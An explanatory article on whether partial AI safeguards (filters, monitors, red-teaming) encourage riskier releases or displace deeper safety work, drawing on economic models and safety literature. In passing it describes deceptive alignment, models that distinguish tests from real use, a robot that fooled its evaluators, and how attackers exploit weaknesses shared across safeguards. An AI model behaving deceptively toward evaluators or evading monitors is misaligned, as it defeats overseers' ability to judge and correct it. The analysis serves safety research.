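# Risk compensation in AI safety: do partial safeguards displace deeper safety work?

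## What partial safeguards are and how they can backfire

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risks when something protects them. A driver with better brakes may follow the next car more closely. Some researchers now ask whether the same thing happens in artificial intelligence, where companies use filters, monitors and tests as safeguards. A company with such a safeguard may feel able to release a more powerful model, or to release it to more people. It may also do less of the slower work that would make the model itself less dangerous. If these responses are large enough, a safeguard that works as intended can still leave the public worse off.

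Some researchers argue that imperfect safeguards can do harm by reassuring the people who decide on releases. Others answer that no single safeguard is reliable, but several imperfect ones together stop more than any one alone. Still others think that competition between companies determines how much safety work they do, regardless of what filters they have.

The idea became famous through a 1975 paper by the economist Sam Peltzman. He argued that seat belts and the other safety devices that United States regulations required from 1966 encouraged more reckless driving, so accidents became more common but less harmful, and the number of drivers killed did not change. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he has since called the study "a primitive piece of work" and says the current dispute is about the size of the response. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall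 and Graham, 1984) found that the response was real but much smaller than the engineering benefit.

### Partial safeguards and deeper safety work

A partial safeguard is a measure that reduces some of a system's risk without changing what makes the system dangerous. For example, a bank might offer its customers a chatbot. The bank is the deployer, the company that puts a general model to a particular use, and the company that trained the model is the developer. The bank can run every reply through an output filter, a second program that blocks any reply containing another person's account number. It can set up a monitoring dashboard that flags customers who keep probing for such information. It can also hire a red team, a group of testers who attack the system as a hostile user would, and then block each trick they find. These measures are useful, and the bank can quickly show them to a regulator,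 but the underlying chatbot is the same and still has access to the same records.

Deeper safety work addresses the source of the risk and usually costs more. The developer can do alignment research, which studies how to make models act as people intend, so that the chatbot is less likely to give out private data. The bank can give the chatbot access only to the logged-in customer's records, which may mean rebuilding software and giving up some uses. Either company can give a safety team or a board the power to stop a release.

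OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any large reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training) run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case counts as deeper safety work, rather than another document to show the regulator, only if a poor one stops the run.

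A rough test for a partial safeguard is to remove it and see whether the underlying problem is still there. Without its filter, the bank's chatbot would give out account numbers as readily as it did before the filter was added. If the chatbot could not open other customers' records, it could not give out their account numbers, with or without a filter.

Whether a safeguard shrinks the source of danger is clear at the extremes but less clear in between. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, separates safeguards "baked into" a model during development from external ones that monitor or control it in use. It counts filters and sandboxing as external, where sandboxing means confining a system so that it cannot, for example, post to the internet or edit files. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*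 (2025) likewise treats access control as a system-level measure, meant to limit harm "even if the model is misaligned". Both documents sort safeguards by where they sit. By the test of whether the source of danger has shrunk, access limits instead belong with deeper work, because the danger of a system that acts on its own comes partly from what it can reach.

Changing the model doesn't guarantee a deep safeguard either. In adversarial training, developers construct attacks on a model and train it to resist them. The technique needs specific examples of each failure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result as a game of cat and mouse, with attackers finding new weaknesses and developers patching them. This is similar to blocking the red team's tricks one at a time. Machine "unlearning" tries to remove the dangerous capability itself, such as knowledge useful for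 biological weapons. It would be a deep safeguard if the removal lasted, but current methods are often fragile.

A measure's place on the scale can also change as models do, so an isolated computing environment that contains one model may be only a partial safeguard against its successor. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that, after a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI concluded that such environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

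Monitoring can have the opposite effect when it comes with the authority to pause work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a scheme in which a likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers an alert. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The same software would be a much weaker safeguard if nobody had to act on its alerts.

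Cost also doesn't reliably distinguish partial safeguards from deeper safety work. A partial safeguard can be expensive. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. Alignment work, meanwhile, can pay for itself. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) point out in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that it makes AI systems more useful, which gives developers a commercial reason to do it.

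### Compensation, displacement, mistaken belief and misleading claims

People often use "backfiring" to describe several different effects of safeguards. *Notes on risk compensation*, by the economist Philip Trammell (2024), distinguishes two of them. Suppose that people outside an AI company do some safety work, and the company then decides how capable a model to build, how widely to deploy it and how much safety work of its own to add. Risk compensation occurs if the outside work leads the company to build a more capable model or deploy it more widely. If the outside work leads the company to cut its own safety work, economists call this crowding out, or more plainly, displacement. Trammell models only risk compensation.

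Trammell's example of possible compensation is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. The technique makes models more reliable, which he suggests may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. This technique changes the model itself, so compensation is evidently not limited to filters and dashboards. Guest and colleagues give an example of displacement, in which a government or foundation that pays for alignment research may only replace research that companies would have done anyway. In their example the new work is much like the work it replaces, whereas the concern about partial safeguards is that shallow work will replace deeper work.

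A company can do either without the other. The bank might offer its chatbot to ten times as many customers while continuing the project to limit access to records. Or it might launch on the original scale and cancel that project. An investigator would find evidence of the wider launch in release decisions and of the cancelled project in budgets and staffing. A rule that dealt with one could easily have no effect on the other.

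A false sense of security is a belief that may or may not lead to action. Guest and colleagues use the term for the mistaken view, among people who decide on deployment or in society at large, that the risk of large-scale accidents or misuse is low. People can misjudge a particular system. In one experiment that Guest and colleagues describe, a robot meant to grasp objects learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, and the human evaluators mistook this for grasping. People can also judge today's systems correctly but wrongly conclude that later ones will be safe too, when the same techniques may not work on them. Or a safeguard may cover one hazard but not a similar one. For example, a model that refuses to advise on dangerous viruses might still advise on other pathogens.

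Such a belief can cause compensation or displacement, but both can also occur without it. A developer that knows exactly how many dangerous requests its filter misses may still decide that the filter makes a wider release worthwhile. Trammell finds that misperceiving the risk can increase the compensation effect, reduce it or leave it unchanged. Better information would therefore help in only some cases.

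Safety-washing means presenting work to other people as a safety advance when it adds little or no safety. Guest and colleagues compare it to greenwashing and define it by motive, as work done more to appear to improve safety than to reduce risk. Outsiders will find motive hard to establish, but with enough access they can at least test whether the work reduced any risk. A company may mislead regulators and customers through safety-washing without believing its own claims. Risk compensation doesn't require such deception, since a company that accurately describes a good filter can still compensate for it by taking more risks.

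### Adding up the effects

A safeguard's net effect on harm has three parts:

net effect = direct effect + effect of any change in deeper work + effect of any change in exposure

A partial safeguard's direct effect is the harm it prevents if nobody changes anything else. The safeguard can also displace deeper safety work, or lead to risk compensation, which changes exposure. Exposure is the amount of danger that the safeguards have to deal with, and it depends on how capable the model is and how many people can use it.

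Suppose users send a chatbot 100 dangerous requests. Deeper safety work has made the model refuse 50% of them, so 50 get through. The developer then adds a filter that stops 60% of the requests the model doesn't refuse. The direct effect is to reduce the number that get through from 50 to 20.

Suppose the developer, with the filter in place, neglects the deeper work, and the model now refuses only 20% of requests. The model lets 80 requests pass, the filter stops 48 of them, and 32 get through. The developer expected the filter to prevent 30 harmful answers, but the net reduction is only 18. The offset share is the fraction of a safeguard's expected benefit that compensation and displacement take away, here 12 out of 30, or 40%.

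If the developer also releases the model more widely and dangerous requests double, 64 get through. That is 14 more than before there was any filter. In terms of the sum above, the direct effect is −30, the loss of deeper work adds 12 and the extra exposure adds 32. (The split depends on the order of counting. If the requests double before the deeper work declines, the figures are 20 for exposure and 24 for deeper work, with the same total.)

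| Case | Dangerous requests | Deeper work stops | Filter stops | Get through | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 50 | – | 50 | – |
| Filter, nothing else changes | 100 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0% |
| Filter, less deeper work | 100 | 20 | 48 | 32 | 40% |
| Filter, less deeper work, double the requests | 200 | 40 | 96 | 64 | 147% |

A company that publishes the number of requests its filter has blocked would report the figures in the filter column, which are 30, 48 and 96. The number would look best in the case where the public is worst off.

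A safeguard can therefore displace deeper work and still help. The developer has let its deeper work slide, but with 32 requests getting through, users are still safer than they were when 50 did. That comparison is the one to use in judging whether the filter was worth adding. Whether the developer should have kept up the deeper work depends on comparing 32 with the 20 that would have got through if it had. One can approve of the filter and still object to the neglect.

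In this example, displacement alone could not make the filter backfire. Even if deeper work stopped nothing, 100 requests would reach the filter and 40 would get through, fewer than the original 50. A filter that stops 60% of requests backfires only if the number reaching it grows to more than two and a half times its original level. Once the model refuses only 20%, a rise of about 56% in dangerous requests is enough to do that. A filter that stops only 20% can backfire much more easily. It would cut the original 50 to 40, but the same decline in deeper work would then let 64 through with no increase in requests. A safeguard is most likely to backfire if it stops few dangerous requests but reassures people a lot.

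Traffic researchers have used the same measure for decades. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Leonard Evans (1991) writes the actual change in safety as (1 + f) times the change engineers would expect if road users behaved as before. The offset share is −f, so f is −0.4 in the 40% case, and any value below −1 means that the safety measure did harm. f can also be positive. If the filter's records showed the developer where the model was weak, and better training raised the model's refusal rate to 60%, only 16 requests would get through and the benefit would exceed the 30 expected. Evans also quotes R. J. Smeed, who wrote in 1949 that drivers would nearly always use some of the benefit of better roads to go faster, but saw no reason why this should exactly cancel the gain.

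Evans disliked the term "risk compensation" because it names a cause before anyone has shown one. The same objection applies to the offset share, because neglected research and a wider release can produce the same total. If the developer kept all its deeper work but a wider release raised dangerous requests from 100 to 160, half would get past the model, the filter would stop 48 of those, and 32 would get through. The offset would still be 40%.

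The example also treats every request as equally harmful and has the filter catch a fixed share of the requests that reach it. In practice, a more capable model may do more damage with each answer. The filter may also miss the same requests that get past the model. In such a shared failure, one weakness defeats several safeguards at once, so the direct effect is smaller than 30 and less displacement is needed to cancel it.

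Putting real numbers in the table requires estimating what the company would have researched and released without the filter. Evans thought that even for roads, which have long crash records, the uncertainty was generally too great to put a specific number on f. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards. Evidence on how well those safeguards work in everyday use is also limited, so even their direct effect is often unknown.

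## The case that partial safeguards backfire

The case that partial safeguards backfire rests mainly on argument, because there is so little data on what companies would have done without a given safeguard. Its proponents usually apply it to alignment research as well as to filters and monitoring, and most want more safety work of some kind.

### False reassurance

Guest and colleagues are particularly concerned that people could misjudge a system because of deceptive alignment, in which a model with its own goals behaves well during training so that the developer will deploy it. In 2023 they regarded this as hypothetical, since the systems of the time did not seem capable of it. Misuse can surprise a developer more simply, when users get round a block that the developer thought would stop harmful requests. A possible example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2016 and took down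 after online trolls got it to post abusive tweets.

A safeguard that works can also reassure people too much, so that governments don't introduce the rules that more capable systems will need. Guest and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which was blatantly misaligned. Microsoft could apparently have improved it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but they suggest it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't. The chatbot did little harm and made more people aware of alignment problems, whereas the technique would not necessarily have worked on later systems. This argument depends on somebody acting on the warning, and Guest and colleagues mention no rule or research programme that resulted from it.

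Safety-washing adds to the problem. Guest and colleagues think AI may be especially prone to it because safety techniques often improve the product too, so a company could describe ordinary product development as safety work.

Better information would help with all of these problems. Guest and colleagues recommend outside audits, expert assessments of companies' safety claims, and releasing models in ways that let developers withdraw them.

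### The dangerous valley

Better information would not help if the developer already understands the risk and is willing to take it. Suppose releasing a system would earn its developer $10 billion, and a catastrophe would cost the developer $20 billion, everything it has. Society would gain $20 billion from the release but lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe. On average, the developer comes out ahead if the chance of catastrophe is below 50%, but society comes out ahead only if it is below 2%. Guest and colleagues call the range in between the dangerous valley, where a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else.

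If the chance of catastrophe is 60%, the developer doesn't release the system and nobody is hurt. If a filter cuts the chance to 10%, the developer releases it, and society has an expected net loss of $80 billion (a 10% chance of losing $1 trillion, minus the $20 billion gain). If a second safeguard then cuts the chance to 1%, society has an expected net gain of $10 billion. The first safeguard does harm only because the developer releases the system before anyone has added the second.

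The valley exists because the developer would keep much of the gain and bear little of the loss. Regulators can also lead society into it if their view of acceptable risk differs from the public's. A company may enter it even before releasing a model, when it decides whether to start or continue training one that could be dangerous even inside the company.

Guest and colleagues would deal with the valley by changing who decides on a release and what they stand to gain. Governments could require a licence for risky models. In the example above, a regulator that used society's figures would refuse the release until the chance of catastrophe was below 2%, so the first filter would do no harm. Developers could also promise to share very large profits, and tighter security around models would leave fewer companies or thieves able to release a dangerous one. Guest and colleagues expect alignment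 work to be very beneficial overall if such measures are in place. Their argument therefore supports combining safeguards with limits on release rather than abandoning safeguards.

### Postponing a failure that is certain to come

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) reach a much harsher conclusion in *AI Safety*. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and let her climb higher before she fell. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, but a fall from higher up might kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

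Their argument about AI has the same structure, with four premises:

1. **Certain Failure:** a safety failure will occur. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting Worse:** the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. **Comparison:** we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide the safety measure than if we don't.
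4. **Common Decency:** if we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't take it.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measure. Premises 2 and 3 are about expected outcomes, so a lucky exception doesn't refute them. Someone who falls from higher up a cliff may happen to land safely, but higher falls are still worse on average. The argument also doesn't apply to most ordinary safety measures. Sterilizing a scalpel, for example, doesn't help it become more dangerous.

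In this argument, the safeguard does harm by postponing the first failure, because AI grows more powerful with time. The harm doesn't depend on anyone becoming more reckless. Cappelen and colleagues are therefore not persuaded by the reply that safeguards make disasters rarer. If disasters are rarer, the next one will come later, when AI is more powerful.

They consider three better replies. The first, which they call Optimism, is that safety can improve faster than danger grows, so failure isn't certain. They answer that every safety mechanism depends on fallible people and equipment, which limits its reliability. Near-perfect safety also takes great precision, whereas causing damage takes none. AI might help with the safety work, but even if its power to protect always roughly matched its power to harm, a brief lapse would be enough for disaster.

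The second reply, Mitigation, is to accept that failure will come and try to limit the damage, as a net under the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues think this faces the same obstacles and is even harder, because some damage is irreversible. But they don't object to ordinary measures, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI is about to release. They also say that fixing handles to the rock could be a good idea, because although the handles would help the climber get higher, she could also grab them on the way down.

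According to the third reply, holism, we should count all the consequences, not just the first failure. A bad early failure might teach us something, or AI's benefits might outweigh the eventual catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues find the first argument inadequate and the second too speculative. They concede more to another version, which they illustrate with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but you should obviously still save it.

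Cappelen and colleagues answer that the AI case is less clear-cut. Destroying the village might lead the town to protect itself, and an AI industry with no accidents might attract more money and reach catastrophe sooner. They accept that this complicates the overall effect. This is a large concession, because many partial safeguards are like saving the village. A filter that stops one attack saves the people that attack would have killed. Showing that the filter was a mistake would require evidence that small AI disasters prevent larger ones, and they offer none. Certain Failure is also hard to establish. If there is a fair chance that people will learn to control powerful AI, delaying a failure may give them time to prevent it.

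Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that is hard to believe. In the comments on *AI safety a climb to armageddon*, a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that it overlooks a pause, the central measure that safety advocates are asking for. A pause, unlike chalk, keeps the climber where she is. If the pause holds, the Comparison premise is false. The paper does list bans on some AI research and hardware restrictions among the policies that might follow from its argument. The argument is therefore compatible with one kind of deeper safety work, the power to stop, though it counts against much alignment research.

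### Safety that helps sell the product

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues more concretely that safety work leads to more powerful AI by making AI easier to sell. His main example in *ASI existential risk* (2025) is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Chatbots were often offensive before developers adopted this technique. It made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the press, and ChatGPT became one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history. Its success helped start a heavily funded race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every intellectual task.

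In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) thinks the greatest danger is the power that AI systems will give to whoever uses them. Even if each company keeps control of its own model, armies and criminals can build or adapt others. He compares aligning a model to making matches "safe". Societies control fire mainly through building materials, alarms and fire codes, on which the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year in 2014. He believes that the equivalent work for AI, such as defending the world against engineered viruses, is slower and more expensive than alignment, and that the market rewards it less. Meanwhile, AI companies train more and more people to work on alignment. On his account, alignment displaces this other work across society rather than within one company's budget.

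He also gives an example of a safeguard that he thinks would be easy to remove. Evo 2 is an AI model that the Arc Institute trained on DNA from about 128,000 genomes. The institute left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the model is very bad at generating viruses that could infect people. But the institute published the model and its training code, and Nielsen is nearly certain that others could quickly undo the protection by training the model on the missing viruses. This would be a case of risk compensation if leaving the viruses out made the institute more willing to publish, but Nielsen doesn't show that it did.

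Nielsen believes that many people doing alignment work at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. His account of ChatGPT shows that a safety technique helped a product succeed, but what would have happened without it is less clear. Companies had strong commercial reasons to make their chatbots polite and might soon have found another way to do so. Nielsen calls alignment "market-supplied safety", and any one alignment researcher makes less difference to the speed of the race if the market supplies it more reliably.

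### How large the effect could be

None of the arguments so far establishes when the harm from a company's response would exceed the benefit of the safeguard. *Notes on risk compensation* works this out for a single AI lab with no competitors. The lab chooses C, which represents how capable its AI is and how widely the lab deploys it. People outside the lab have already done an amount S of safety work. The chance that the AI causes no catastrophe, which Trammell calls the probability of survival, is e^(−C/S). Survival is certain if C is zero and becomes less likely as C rises, but more slowly if S is large.

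If there is no catastrophe, the AI is worth C + k to the lab. Catastrophe counts as zero, and k is how much better than catastrophe the lab considers life without AI. Trammell measures C by its value to the lab, so each extra unit of C is worth exactly one. The lab then chooses C to maximize its expected payoff:

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

A small increase in C raises the second factor at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the first at a rate of 1/S. The lab keeps raising C until the two rates are equal, which happens when C + k = S. If S is greater than k, its best choice is therefore:

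C = S − k

If S is less than k, no amount of AI is worth the risk to the lab, and it chooses C = 0. Otherwise, putting S − k in place of C gives the probability of survival:

e^(−(S − k)/S) = e^(−(1 − k/S))

As S grows, k/S shrinks, and for any positive k the probability of survival falls. More safety work makes catastrophe more likely.

For example, let k be 1. With S at 2, the lab chooses C = 1 and the probability of survival is 61%. If outsiders double their safety work to 4, the lab raises C to 3, and survival falls to 47%. If the lab had kept C at 1, survival would have risen to 78%. Survival therefore drops by 13 percentage points instead of rising by 17, which is an offset share of 178%.

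The lab is acting rationally. Its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89, whereas keeping C at 1 would have given it only 1.56. When S doubles, the lab could double C and keep the probability of survival the same. But it wants to double C + k, and k is fixed, so C has to more than double. Trammell compares safety work to an improvement in carrot farming, which makes carrots cheaper, so people buy more carrots and may buy fewer potatoes. In his model, capability corresponds to the carrots and survival to the potatoes.

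The same model can produce a dangerous valley. Suppose the public gets the same benefit from AI as the lab does, but values life without AI at 10 rather than 1. The lab starts deploying AI once S passes 1, but the public would want it to wait until S passes 10. Even above 10, the lab chooses a higher C than the public would like. As a result, the public is worse off than it would be without AI from the time S passes 1 until it reaches about 17.

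#### If life without AI is no better than catastrophe

If k is zero, the lab is indifferent between catastrophe and life without AI. It sets C equal to S, and the probability of survival is 37% however much safety work anyone does. With a different survival curve, Trammell gets two-thirds, but safety work still doesn't change the probability.

If k is negative, the lab considers life without AI worse than catastrophe, and safety work helps. With k at −1, doubling S from 2 to 4 raises the probability of survival from 22% to 29%. It would have risen to 47% if the lab had kept C constant, so the lab's change in C cancels about three-quarters of the benefit. Trammell thinks a positive k is more typical. Safety work then backfires, even though a lab with a positive k has more to lose. When S is 4, that lab still has a 47% chance of survival, compared with 29% for the lab with a negative k.

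#### If capability has a ceiling

So far we have assumed that the lab can always gain by raising C. In practice, its gains from more capable or more widely deployed AI would be limited even if the AI were perfectly safe. Once the lab reaches that limit, it has no reason to raise C in response to further safety work. The table keeps k at 1 and compares a lab that has no limit with one that gains nothing by raising C above 3.

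| Safety work (S) | C without a ceiling | Survival without a ceiling | C with a ceiling of 3 | Survival with a ceiling of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |

With a ceiling, safety work first lowers the probability of survival and then raises it. The probability is 61% when S is 2 and doesn't return to that level until S reaches 6. Trammell sees a similar pattern in aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced the risk of each flight, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

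Trammell points out that the sharp change at the ceiling is a simplification. He expects a real lab to respond less and less as it approaches the ceiling, but never to stop entirely.

#### If the lab misjudges the risk

If the lab always believes outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they really have, it chooses C = 2S − k. With k at 1, the probability of survival is 22% when S is 2 and 17% when S is 4, both much lower than for the lab that judges the risk correctly. Yet doubling the safety work reduces survival by the same proportion, about 22%, for both labs. This kind of overconfidence is dangerous, but it doesn't make the lab respond more strongly to new safety work.

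More safety work can lower the probability of survival if a lab overrates each addition. If the lab thinks that doubling safety work makes it four times as effective, an increase in safety work lowers the probability of survival from 22% to 2%. If the lab underrates additions, so that four times the work seems only twice as effective, the same increase lowers it only from 81% to 78%. Trammell therefore suggests preferring safety work that reduces risk by more than people think it does.

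The lab may also misjudge which systems a safeguard works on, which matters particularly for partial safeguards. Suppose S is 2, k is 1, and a new filter has the same effect as doubling S for any system with C up to 1 but is useless on more capable ones. A lab that knows this stays at C = 1, because the filter wouldn't help if it raised C, and the probability of survival rises from 61% to 78%. If the lab wrongly thinks the filter works on any system, it raises C to 3, and survival falls to 22%. Guest and colleagues warn of the same mistake of expecting current techniques to work on future systems.

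A safeguard with a known limit can therefore be less likely to backfire than a more general one. Trammell recommends looking for work of this sort, which makes the system a company would have deployed anyway much safer but doesn't do the same for the system it was too worried to deploy.

### A lab that isn't holding back

The main objection to the backfire view came from a commenter on *Notes on risk compensation*. A safeguard can relax a lab's restraint only if the lab is holding back because of safety. The commenter did not think developers were holding back much, and thought the world might go "full steam ahead until it gets death or glory". In that case, safety work would reduce risk without weakening any restraint. A reader of *AI safety a climb to armageddon* made a similar point, that people seemed to be rushing ahead even when they knew of no promising alignment methods.

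In the model, a lab that isn't holding back is at its ceiling, the level of C beyond which it has nothing to gain. Again let S be 2 and k be 1, and suppose the ceiling is 1. The lab chooses C = 1, and the probability of survival is 61%, the same as for the lab with no ceiling. If S doubles, the lab with the ceiling keeps C at 1 and survival rises to 78%, while the other lab raises C and survival falls to 47%. Before S doubles, nobody could tell the two labs apart by their AI models or their level of risk. Telling them apart would require knowing what each lab would build if safety were no concern, and the best evidence of that is what it has delayed or withheld.

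Trammell, who published the post in May 2024, largely agreed with the commenter about the AI of the time. He thought safety concerns were not restraining developers much, because even the most advanced systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous. But he saw a good chance that this would change. If developers could build a system that offered utopia when it worked but carried a large risk of disaster, they would have a strong reason to hold back, and safety work could then greatly weaken that restraint. He compared this to heroin, which fewer people use than alcohol, presumably because it is so dangerous. He thought that if heroin were exactly as safe as alcohol, it would probably become more popular than alcohol is now, and would eventually kill more people than alcohol does.

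AI systems are far more capable than in May 2024, so the objection depends on whether developers have begun to hold back. Trammell says he doesn't know whether risk compensation is a large or small effect in AI, and that his post isn't specific enough to settle any particular case. He guesses that in most fields it offsets only part of the benefit of safety work. People also take time to respond to a new safeguard, so the risk is lower until they do.

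The commenter also argued that if most developers hold back, the danger comes from whichever developer underestimates the risk most and presses ahead. Safety research can help prevent this by giving everyone a similar picture of how dangerous the systems are. Trammell agrees that research of this kind, including tests for dangerous capabilities, doesn't raise the concern in his model. So a red-team report that shows a model is dangerous may make its developer more cautious, while a filter that blocks the attacks in the report may make the developer less cautious.

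The objection also doesn't cover displacement, which Trammell's model leaves out. A lab already going as fast as it can could still cut its safety team. Suppose the lab with a ceiling of 1 did the original 2 units of safety work itself, and drops one of them after outsiders add 2 more. S is then 3, and the probability of survival is 72%, instead of the 78% it would be if the lab had kept both units. Even if the lab dropped all its own safety work, the probability would fall no further than the original 61%.

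## The case that partial safeguards add up

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that because every safety measure can fail, postponing failure may make it worse. Supporters of layered defense agree that every measure can fail, but conclude that developers should use several at once. An unreliable safeguard is still worth having if it stops some of what the others miss. For example, if the bank's filter misses a dangerous request, its monitoring may still flag the customer, and limits on what the chatbot can open may still contain the damage.

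### Several imperfect barriers

The usual picture of layered defense comes from the psychologist James Reason. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that he compared the barriers between a hazard and its victims to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes that open and close at random, and harm occurs only when holes in every slice line up. Some holes are mistakes by frontline workers. Others, which Reason called latent failures, come from poor management decisions or flawed design. A latent failure can put a hole in several slices at once, for example if a company cuts the staff who maintain both its filter and its monitoring.

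Google DeepMind makes the argument for AI in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Its plan against misuse begins with training the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers then monitor for attempts to get around the refusals, and they can restrict dangerous capabilities to vetted users. Security around the model makes it harder to steal a copy and run it without these protections. Google DeepMind would also use AI to strengthen society's defenses, for example by quickly patching critical infrastructure, so that an attacker who gets through does less damage. This last layer resembles the work that Nielsen thinks the market neglects.

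The plan for misaligned models has two lines of defense. The developer first tries to train a model that doesn't pursue harmful goals of its own. In case that fails, the developer also treats the model as an untrusted insider, limiting and watching what it does as a bank would with an employee who might steal.

Developers also use safeguards to make up for uncertain tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies tested new models in 2025, could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. This is layered defense, but it might also be risk compensation if the companies would not have released the models without those safeguards. Such cases may become more common because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous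 capability.

### Time, evidence and teams

Some arguments for early safeguards depend on what they make possible later. The simplest is that they buy time. Google DeepMind considers it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. Some safety approaches that might offer stronger theoretical guarantees may not be ready by then, so the company concentrates on measures, even ones with "rough edges", that developers can quickly add to current training methods.

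The argument that partial safeguards buy time assumes that they displace only some of the deeper work. Suppose the bank's filter will work well for two years, until customers learn to evade it, and limiting the chatbot's access to records will take 18 months. The filter can protect customers until the better safeguard is ready. But if the bank cancels the work on access limits because the filter seems to be working, customers will be exposed after two years, perhaps to a more capable chatbot.

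Early safeguards can also produce evidence of misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' own security analyses, criminals and groups associated with governments are using AI tools in cyberattacks. A company would find it hard to produce such an analysis without looking at how people use its models. This partly addresses the worry that safeguards prevent useful warnings, which Guest and colleagues illustrated with Microsoft's Sydney chatbot. A filter hides some failures from the public, but it can record them for the company. Regulators and other developers will learn from those records only if the company shares them.

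The people who run early safeguards may also learn to do deeper safety work. Someone who reviews a monitor's alerts every day sees how the model fails, and may be well placed to work out why. A company with a filter team has staff, software and a budget that it can redirect when a deeper problem appears. But this benefit is hard to demonstrate, since the same people could spend all their time blocking the latest tricks.

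How a company organizes its teams can affect how well the layers work. Google DeepMind recommends separating the red team from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots. It also suggests giving the red team advantages over a real attacker, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, to make up for the much greater effort a real attacker might put in.

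### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each of which misses 10% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of dangerous requests exploit a weakness that all three safeguards have in common. For example, the requests might be in a language that the developer's staff forgot to cover. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, so among the other 95% of requests it must miss about 5.3% (because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is about 0.10). The share that gets past all three is then:

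0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%

That is some fifty times more than 0.1%, although a test of each safeguard by itself would give the same result in both cases.

| Safeguards | Share of dangerous requests that get through |
|---|---|
| One that misses 10% | 10% |
| Three, independent | 0.1% |
| Three, with a shared failure in 5% of cases | 5.01% |
| The same three, plus a fourth with the same weakness | 5.00% |
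| The same three, plus an independent fourth that misses half of all requests | 2.5% |

Three safeguards that share a weakness still let through half as many requests as one safeguard would. Adding a fourth with the same weakness adds almost nothing, while a much less effective safeguard would help far more if it failed in different cases.

The error matters most if it affects what the developer decides to release. One safeguard lets through 10 of 100 dangerous requests. A developer that adds two more, and believes all three are independent, might release the model so widely that it receives 10,000 dangerous requests, expecting only 10 to get through. Because of the shared failure, about 500 will. In this example, doubling the number of requests would be enough to cancel nearly all the benefit of the extra safeguards.

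Treating holes as random, as Reason does, can also understate the risk of misuse, because attackers look for holes and tell one another where they are. If word of the shared weakness spreads until half of all dangerous requests exploit it, about half will get through. Accident statistics from before anyone was looking for the weakness would not predict this.

### How added protection can reduce security

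After the September 11 attacks in 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the facilities less secure. He identified three ways added protection can backfire: shared failures, shirking and overcompensation. He also noted that leaders have reasons to be seen doing something after a disaster, even if they don't know what caused it.

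Sagan's account of shared failures goes further than the arithmetic above, because a new layer can create a new weakness. One of his examples is aircraft engines. If an aircraft can fly on one engine, and on each flight an engine has a 1% chance of stopping and a 0.01% chance of catching fire and destroying the aircraft, the chance of a crash is about 1% with one engine and 0.03% with two. A third engine barely changes it, and a fourth raises it to 0.04% because the added risk of fire outweighs the benefit of another spare. Similarly, each new guard at a nuclear plant might be working for the terrorists, and an AI monitor that can read every customer's conversations is another system that an intruder could take over.

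Shirking happens when people make less effort because they expect others to do the job. The people who set up safeguards might do this, even though the software itself doesn't. The team training a model may accept a lower refusal rate because it knows a filter will follow. The filter team may then choose a loose setting because staff will review suspicious conversations. Safety work can be displaced this way within a company even if nobody cuts a budget.

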